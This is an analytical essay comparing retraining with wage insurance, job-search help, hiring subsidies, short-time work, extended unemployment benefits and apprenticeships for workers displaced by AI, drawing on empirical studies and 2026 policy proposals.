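A retraining course has to help a displaced worker more than the same money would if the government spent it another way, and the case for retraining looks weakest on this comparison. Wage insurance seems to have paid for itself among American workers around the age of 50, and job-search help costs a tiny fraction of what a course does. But both depend on employers having vacancies, which a severe AI shock could prevent.

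### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance temporarily replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. The main American version was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. A pilot began in 2002, but few people used it, partly because they had to find a new job within 26 weeks. A permanent version without that deadline followed in 2009. Workers from certified plants qualified if they were at least 50 when they started a new job that paid no more than $50,000 a year. The program paid up to half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a maximum total of $10,000.

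Suppose a 54-year-old earned $50,000 until her plant closed and now earns $38,000. In the first year, wage insurance pays her $6,000, half of the $12,000 gap. In the second year she gets only $4,000, because that brings her to the $10,000 maximum. Her total income is $44,000 in the first year, $42,000 in the second and $38,000 from the third year on.

The two years start when she finds a job or when her unemployment benefits run out, whichever comes first. If her benefits last six months and she takes a year to find a job, she has 18 months of payments left and gets $9,000.

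These limits suited factory workers better than they would suit office workers. The insurance adjuster who earned $70,000 would use up the whole $10,000 in one year if her new job paid $50,000, and would get nothing if it paid $51,000. A software developer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $90,000 would also get nothing.

The payment is supposed to get people back to work sooner. With the subsidy, a $38,000 job is worth $44,000 to the 54-year-old, so she has more reason to look for one and is more likely to accept it. Speed matters because employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work longer. The risk is that people take worse jobs than they would have found by waiting.

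### The comparison at age 50

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) used the minimum age of 50 for wage insurance as a quasi-experiment. Workers aged 48 and 50 who lose their jobs at the same plant have similar prospects, but only the older ones can get wage insurance. They excluded people between 48 and a half and 50, since many would turn 50 before they found work. They linked petitions for trade assistance to Census Bureau earnings records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

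Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. Workers at plants whose petitions failed face the same disability rules but can't get wage insurance. If employment at age 50 fell by 5 percentage points among them and rose by 5 at approved plants, the effect of wage insurance would be 10 percentage points.

| Outcome over four years | Workers just too young | Effect of being eligible |
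|---|---|---|
| Time until first new job | 5.9 quarters | 1.0 quarter shorter |
| Total time out of work | 7.2 quarters | 1.3 quarters shorter |
| Found a job at some point | 80% | No detectable change |
| Pay in first full quarter of new job, as share of old pay | 62% | No detectable change |
| Total earnings, not counting the subsidy | $68,630 | +$18,260 |

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but the difference disappeared by the end of the fourth year. Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog, puts the $18,260 earnings gain at about 26 percent. The estimate ranges from about $12,000 to $22,000 under reasonable changes to the method. About two-thirds of the gain comes from being more likely to have work.

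Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people settled for worse jobs. The new jobs were at similar firms and paid about as much. In their explanation, people became less choosy, but returning to work sooner got them better offers, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Despite advocates' hopes, the subsidy did not move people from declining industries into growing ones, though 63 percent of workers changed industry within three years with or without it.

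Wage insurance makes up for lower pay only while the payments last. A 54-year-old who earns $12,000 a year less until she retires at 67 loses $156,000 in total and receives $10,000 from the insurance.

### What wage insurance costs

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the government recovered $10,818 per eligible worker through extra taxes and lower unemployment benefits. The subsidy cost about $2,970 per eligible worker and administration cost about $149, so the government gained roughly $7,700. Studies of other help for adults, including unemployment benefits and most job training, usually find a net cost to the government.

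A national program would probably save less. Slightly over half of the money recovered was unemployment benefits that the government didn't have to pay, and workers in the trade program could draw those for two years or more, while ordinary benefits usually last 26 weeks. If wage insurance gets someone back to work after 15 months instead of 18, ordinary benefits have already stopped, so the government saves nothing on them. Income tax on $18,260, at the 19.3 percent rate that the study assumes, would bring in about $3,500, only a little more than the $3,100 cost. Breaking even would still be a much better result than anyone can confidently expect from the average training program.

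Workers under 50 could still take two years of training under the trade program, and some presumably did, so part of the gap may also reflect lock-in that the older workers avoided. The economists' model of job search, which leaves out training, predicts a return to work about half a quarter sooner, which is half the effect they measured. The difference is within the margin of error, but lock-in could explain some of it. If it does, the $18,260 figure would be too high for workers who aren't offered training, but the case for wage insurance over training would be stronger for people of about 50.

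The only head-to-head comparison is a rough one. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used Virginia's records and found that wage insurance and the trade program's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. The average recipient of wage insurance got $5,600, while training and income support cost about $22,500 per recipient per year. If the effects are similar, wage insurance is far better value for this age group.

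Results elsewhere were less encouraging. Canada randomly offered some displaced workers in five cities 75 percent of the gap between their old and new wages for two years, with modest effects. Germany paid people aged 50 and over half of the gap in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but the estimates were too imprecise to show much. Both programs had rules that kept people out. Canadians had to find full-time work within 26 weeks, a deadline that more than 40 percent of the eligible Americans who found work would have missed. Germans had to apply before starting the new job. These rules plausibly explain the weaker results, but the favorable evidence still comes from a single program.

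That program was also too small for the study to detect crowding out on the scale of the French placement experiment, since fewer than 0.3 percent of new unemployment claimants were eligible. Employers didn't know which applicants were eligible, but if every displaced worker over 50 had wage insurance, some firms might offer lower wages and let the government make up half of the difference.

Cost is not a serious obstacle to wage insurance for older workers. About 370,000 long-tenured workers aged 55 or over lose their jobs in an average year. If half of them drew the average payment of $5,600, it would cost about $1 billion, compared with about $19 billion for opening the whole trade program to long-tenured workers.

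### Job-search help

Job-search help usually means a meeting or two with a counselor, who goes over the job seeker's résumé, suggests vacancies and helps plan the search. In American programs for people on unemployment benefits, the counselor often also checks that recipients are looking for work.

The best-known recent trial took place in Nevada in 2009, when unemployment was above 10 percent. A lottery decided which new claimants had to attend a meeting that combined an eligibility check with personal help. Those called in drew about three fewer weeks of benefits, which saved roughly $870 per person, while the program cost about $200 each. Dayanand Manoli, Marios Michaelides and Ankur Patel later used tax records to show that those called in had higher employment and earnings for years.

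Nevada's results were unusually good. A similar program reduced time on benefits by a little over a week in a later federal trial in Indiana, New York, Washington and Wisconsin. Job-search help in the New Jersey trial of the 1980s reduced it by about half a week. The counseling in the large federal voucher trial raised earnings for about two years at most. Evaluators have repeatedly found that job-search help has a small effect, and it is cheap enough that a small effect covers its cost.

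Part of the effect may come from requiring people to attend, rather than from the help they get. Dan Black, Jeffrey Smith and colleagues studied a Kentucky program of the 1990s that required some claimants to attend services. The program cut time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks and raised earnings by more than $1,000 in the following year. But much of the drop in claims came when people received the letter calling them in, before anybody had helped them. Some had probably found work already, and others may have decided that the benefit was no longer worth the trouble. The requirement saves public money either way, but it won't do much for a bookkeeper who is already looking as hard as she can.

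One training slot costs $13,000, as much as Nevada's meeting for 65 people. If each meeting saved $870 in benefits, together they would save about $56,500. Training can help each person more in the long run, so the two are not close substitutes. But in the Texas trial, displaced workers gained almost nothing when a course was added to job-search help.

Crowding out is the main reason to discount these figures. The Nevada evaluation compared claimants in the program with others competing for the same scarce jobs, so part of the savings may reflect people left out by the lottery staying on benefits longer, as in the French experiment.

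Job-search help would be more useful to a bookkeeper if it showed her where else her skills are useful, instead of only sending her to the few remaining bookkeeping vacancies. Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller tested this with jobseekers in Scotland who came to a computer room each week to look for real jobs. For half of them, the search page suggested occupations that people with their background often move into. The jobseekers who saw these suggestions looked at a wider range of jobs and got more interviews, especially if they had been searching narrowly and had been unemployed for a few months. Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Policy Framework*, describes the effect of such systems on reemployment in several countries as modest. They are still worth having because they cost almost nothing per person.

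### Paying employers to hire or keep people

A hiring subsidy temporarily lowers the cost of a new employee. Private-sector subsidies did well in the European program comparison, but their average result is weak evidence of how many of the jobs were new. Suppose a government pays $4,000 for each of 100 hires, and firms would have made 80 of them anyway. The government spends $400,000 to create 20 jobs, or $20,000 per new job.

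Pierre Cahuc, Stéphane Carcillo and Thomas Le Barbanchon made one of the most careful estimates of a hiring subsidy's effects. During the 2009 recession, France cut payroll taxes for firms with fewer than 10 employees that hired low-wage workers. The economists compared these firms with slightly larger ones and found that the subsidy raised employment without raising wages. They attribute its success largely to three features: it was unexpected, so firms couldn't delay hiring to wait for it; it was temporary; and it covered jobs whose wages could not easily rise to absorb it. They calculated that a permanent subsidy in jobs with more flexible pay would cost much more per job.

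A lasting fall in the demand for clerks would call for permanent hiring subsidies. Subsidizing firms to hire bookkeepers would mostly keep people in a shrinking occupation, and they would lose their jobs when the subsidy ended. A subsidy for hiring displaced bookkeepers into any occupation avoids this problem. They would also learn the new work on the job, without giving up pay to attend a course.

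Short-time work keeps people with their current employer. If a firm has 20 percent less work, it cuts everyone's hours by 20 percent instead of laying off a fifth of its staff, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, an opinion piece, credits Germany's version with preventing a rise in unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis.

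Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais estimated the effects of Italy's program in the same recession, using the rule that it covered only firms above a certain size. Firms that used the program cut hours per worker by about 40 percent and employed many more people than they otherwise would have. But the least productive firms were the most likely to use it. That matters little in a short recession, but when the drop in demand lasts, the subsidy ties workers to failing firms and makes it harder for more productive firms to hire them.

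Suppose an insurer buys software that does a fifth of its claims clerks' work. Short-time work would spread the lost hours across the clerks, but the loss would be permanent, and next year's version may do another fifth of the work. The public would be paying to delay layoffs. The delay has some value if the clerks use their free day each week for something like a part-time course, which they could take without losing any more pay.

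Anthropic proposes a tax credit, paid over several years, for firms that adopt AI and move existing staff into "substantially different roles". Requiring a new role is a sensible answer to the Italian problem. But a tax office would struggle to judge whether a claims clerk who becomes a "claims quality associate" has changed jobs, and Anthropic itself warns that the credit could invite fraud and prop up unproductive firms.

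### Longer unemployment benefits

Economists have long worried that longer unemployment benefits make people search less for work. This is hard to test because the United States extends benefits when unemployment is high, so in a simple comparison the recession's effects would look like effects of the benefits.

Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis used errors in state unemployment data to estimate how longer unemployment benefits affect unemployment. How long a state's benefits last depends on the unemployment rate reported at the time, which statisticians later correct, so some states got longer benefits by mistake. Compared with states that had the same true unemployment rate, an extra month of benefits raised unemployment by at most 0.02 percentage points. The extension from 26 to 99 weeks after the 2008 crisis would therefore have raised the national rate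 by at most about 0.3 points, or 500,000 people, while millions relied on the payments.

Hyman and colleagues put the average benefit payment at $5,031 a quarter, so a 26-week extension costs about $10,000 for each worker who uses all of it, nearly as much as an average course. The extension doesn't raise a worker's pay in the next job, but it prevents the sharp cut in spending that families make when benefits run out, and it gives the worker time to take a course if they want one.

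One objection to extended benefits in an AI transition is that people would wait for office jobs that are not coming back. That concern is a reason to offer wage insurance, which rewards taking another job, alongside the longer benefits. Marinescu (2025) notes in *Resilient by Design* that research usually finds extended benefits have limited effects on job search. She adds that the concern matters less if jobs become scarce across the economy, since reduced searching would then leave few jobs unfilled.

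### Apprenticeships and training by employers

Apprentices are employees, so they earn wages while they train, which makes lock-in much smaller, and they have an employer when they finish. But employers choose their apprentices, and the ones who finish are probably those who were doing well, so it is hard to tell what the training added. Mathematica estimated in 2012 that people who entered registered apprenticeships in ten American states earned about $99,000 more over their careers than similar people who did not. The estimate adjusts for earlier earnings, but it is an association and could be too high.

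Josef Fersterer, Jörn-Steffen Pischke and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer found better evidence in Austria by studying apprentices whose firms went bankrupt. A bankruptcy cuts some apprenticeships short for reasons unrelated to the apprentice's ability. Apprentices earned a few percent more for each additional year of training they had completed. That gain is smaller than the American figure suggests, and the apprentices were young people starting out in a country where every employer knows what the certificate means.

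The effect of ordinary workplace training is even easier to misjudge. Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek compared Dutch workers who took a course with people who had wanted to take one but missed it because of a chance event, such as a family emergency. Training appeared to raise pay a lot in a simple comparison, but the effect fell to nearly zero when they compared trained workers only with this group. The simple comparison was misleading because the workers employers chose to train were already headed for higher pay.

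The result is about pay, so training might still have helped people keep their jobs. But an employer has little reason to retrain someone whose job it plans to cut, and none once she has left.

Apprenticeships would probably help the accounting graduate, who needs practical experience, more than the 54-year-old. But they can expand only as fast as employers are willing to hire. A firm that has stopped hiring junior bookkeepers won't hire apprentice bookkeepers without a subsidy, and the subsidy would raise the same questions as any other.

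### The alternatives side by side

| Policy | Effect in the best evidence | Public cost per person | Who benefits most | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training program | $1,000 a year more per offer | About $13,000 | Low-income adults | Strong for them, weak for displaced workers |
| Wage insurance | $18,260 more over four years | About $3,100, and the government may recover it all | Workers around 50 who can find a lower-paid job | Good, but from one small program |
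| Job-search help | Half a week to three weeks less on benefits | About $200 in Nevada | People with skills that employers still want | Strong on benefits, weak on crowding out |
| Hiring subsidies | More jobs at small French firms | High if firms would have hired anyway | Low-wage jobseekers | Good for temporary subsidies |
| Short-time work | Shorter hours and fewer layoffs | Part of the pay for lost hours | Workers whose firms will recover | Good for recessions, discouraging for lasting decline |
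| Longer unemployment benefits | Steadier income, with a small rise in unemployment | About $10,000 for 26 more weeks | People who can't find work | Good |
| Apprenticeships | A few percent more pay per year of training | Varies, since employers pay the wages | Young people | Fair abroad, mostly associations in the US |
| Training by employers | Close to zero on pay in the most careful comparison | Usually none | People who keep their jobs | Weak |

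The effects can't be compared directly because evaluators measured different outcomes over different periods. For displaced workers in their fifties, wage insurance and job-search help still look like better things to fund first than an average course. For younger workers, the strongest alternative is a good sector program. If the 38-year-old records clerk earned $4,844 more a year after a Per Scholas course, her gain over four years would exceed the four-year gain in the wage insurance study, and the raise might continue. No American study has tested wage insurance on workers her age, who have longer to benefit from changing industry.

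### What happens when there are too few jobs

In the earlier example of a town with 200 jobseekers and 100 vacancies, job-search help might fill the vacancies in one month instead of three, and wage insurance might persuade people to take the worst-paid ones. Both would be useful, because an unfilled job produces nothing. But 100 people would still have no job, and wage insurance would pay them nothing. In the American study, eligibility for wage insurance brought people back to work sooner but did not change the share who found a job within four years. About a fifth of those eligible did not find one in that time.

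Wage insurance could add some employment, because if more people are willing to work for $38,000, some employers will create jobs at that wage. For example, a care home that couldn't staff another wing at that wage might now open one. Nobody has measured this effect at scale, and it depends on there being useful work at wages people can live on.

Income support works with or without vacancies, but many people in the United States can't get it. Ordinary unemployment benefits run out, and they require recent work. Equitable Growth wants policymakers to strengthen social insurance for new and returning jobseekers and the underemployed as well as the unemployed. Without that change, longer benefits would not help a graduate who never got a first job or a freelance translator whose clients left. A government that expects AI to reduce hiring more than it causes layoffs should widen eligibility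 first.

### The 2026 policy packages

Anthropic's framework for the United States, published in June, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate and treats the earlier measures as a way to gain time.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5 percent | Wage insurance, grants for training tied to employers, easier occupational licensing, tax credits for keeping staff, investment accounts for all Americans |
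| About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically, extra help for hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support that moves toward the same amount for everyone, new taxes, possibly a universal basic income |

Anthropic's proposal matches the evidence fairly well. It puts policies that speed people into jobs first and expands income support as jobs become scarce. Its weak point is how governments would know when to act. A government watching mainly the unemployment rate would have missed the drop in hiring of young people for jobs exposed to AI. Anthropic also suggests watching labor force participation, wages and underemployment, but does not say what level of any of them should prompt action.

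In June 2026, Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* called for combining limits on automation, incentives for employers and workers, a stronger safety net, and longer-term changes such as a shorter working week. It listed training everyone for the jobs of the future as an example of silver-bullet thinking, but praised apprenticeships as a cause that both parties support. In August, Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argued instead that AI's effects will be uneven and therefore call for targeted, adaptive policy rather than sweeping intervention. In November, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued that uncertainty about the size and speed of job loss is no excuse for failing to pass policies that can help workers now.

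The June Brookings paper and Anthropic disagree most clearly about slowing automation. The paper recommends that governments use "brakes", such as state rules that keep a person involved in automated decisions, to buy time. Anthropic would support rules that slow displacement only if they applied to every firm and disruption reached its second tier, where it exceeds the economy's ability to adapt. Anthropic sells the technology, so its preference for acting late is unsurprising. Rules that start at 10 percent unemployment would also come after most of the harm they were meant to prevent.

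Proposals also differ on whether help should depend on AI having caused the job loss. Marinescu proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" that would give workers displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* counters that forecasts of who will need help are unreliable. For example, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested ten years ago that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason. The trade program had trouble proving what caused job losses and reaching workers, which supports helping people regardless of why they lost their jobs.

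An AI-specific tax could fund general help for displaced workers. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would create an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund" for training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net. Senator Ron Wyden's bill, introduced in October, would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and let them last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

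Wage insurance has attracted support for decades without becoming a general program. Robert Litan argued in 2015 that it should appeal to Democrats because it cushions people who can't return to their old pay, and to Republicans because it is "targeted and inexpensive", according to Brookings (2016). He has since published a costed version for AI, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Among technology companies, Google backed eight bipartisan proposals to expand training and support workers, while Anthropic's list also includes wage insurance and licensing reform, according to *Economic Stabilizers* in the newsletter The Job.

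Proposals differ most on what to offer people if there is not enough work. The Economic Security Project's *Five Places to Start on the AI Transition* favors an income floor and suggests that a four-day week could become normal. Others would have the government create jobs. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would tax AI tokens, the units of text that AI models process, to pay for building homes and infrastructure and for child care and elder care.

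Temporary public jobs did poorly in the European program comparison, but those evaluations measured whether the jobs led to private ones. If private employers no longer need enough people, public jobs help by employing people directly, and a better test is whether what they produce, such as housing and child care, is worth the cost.
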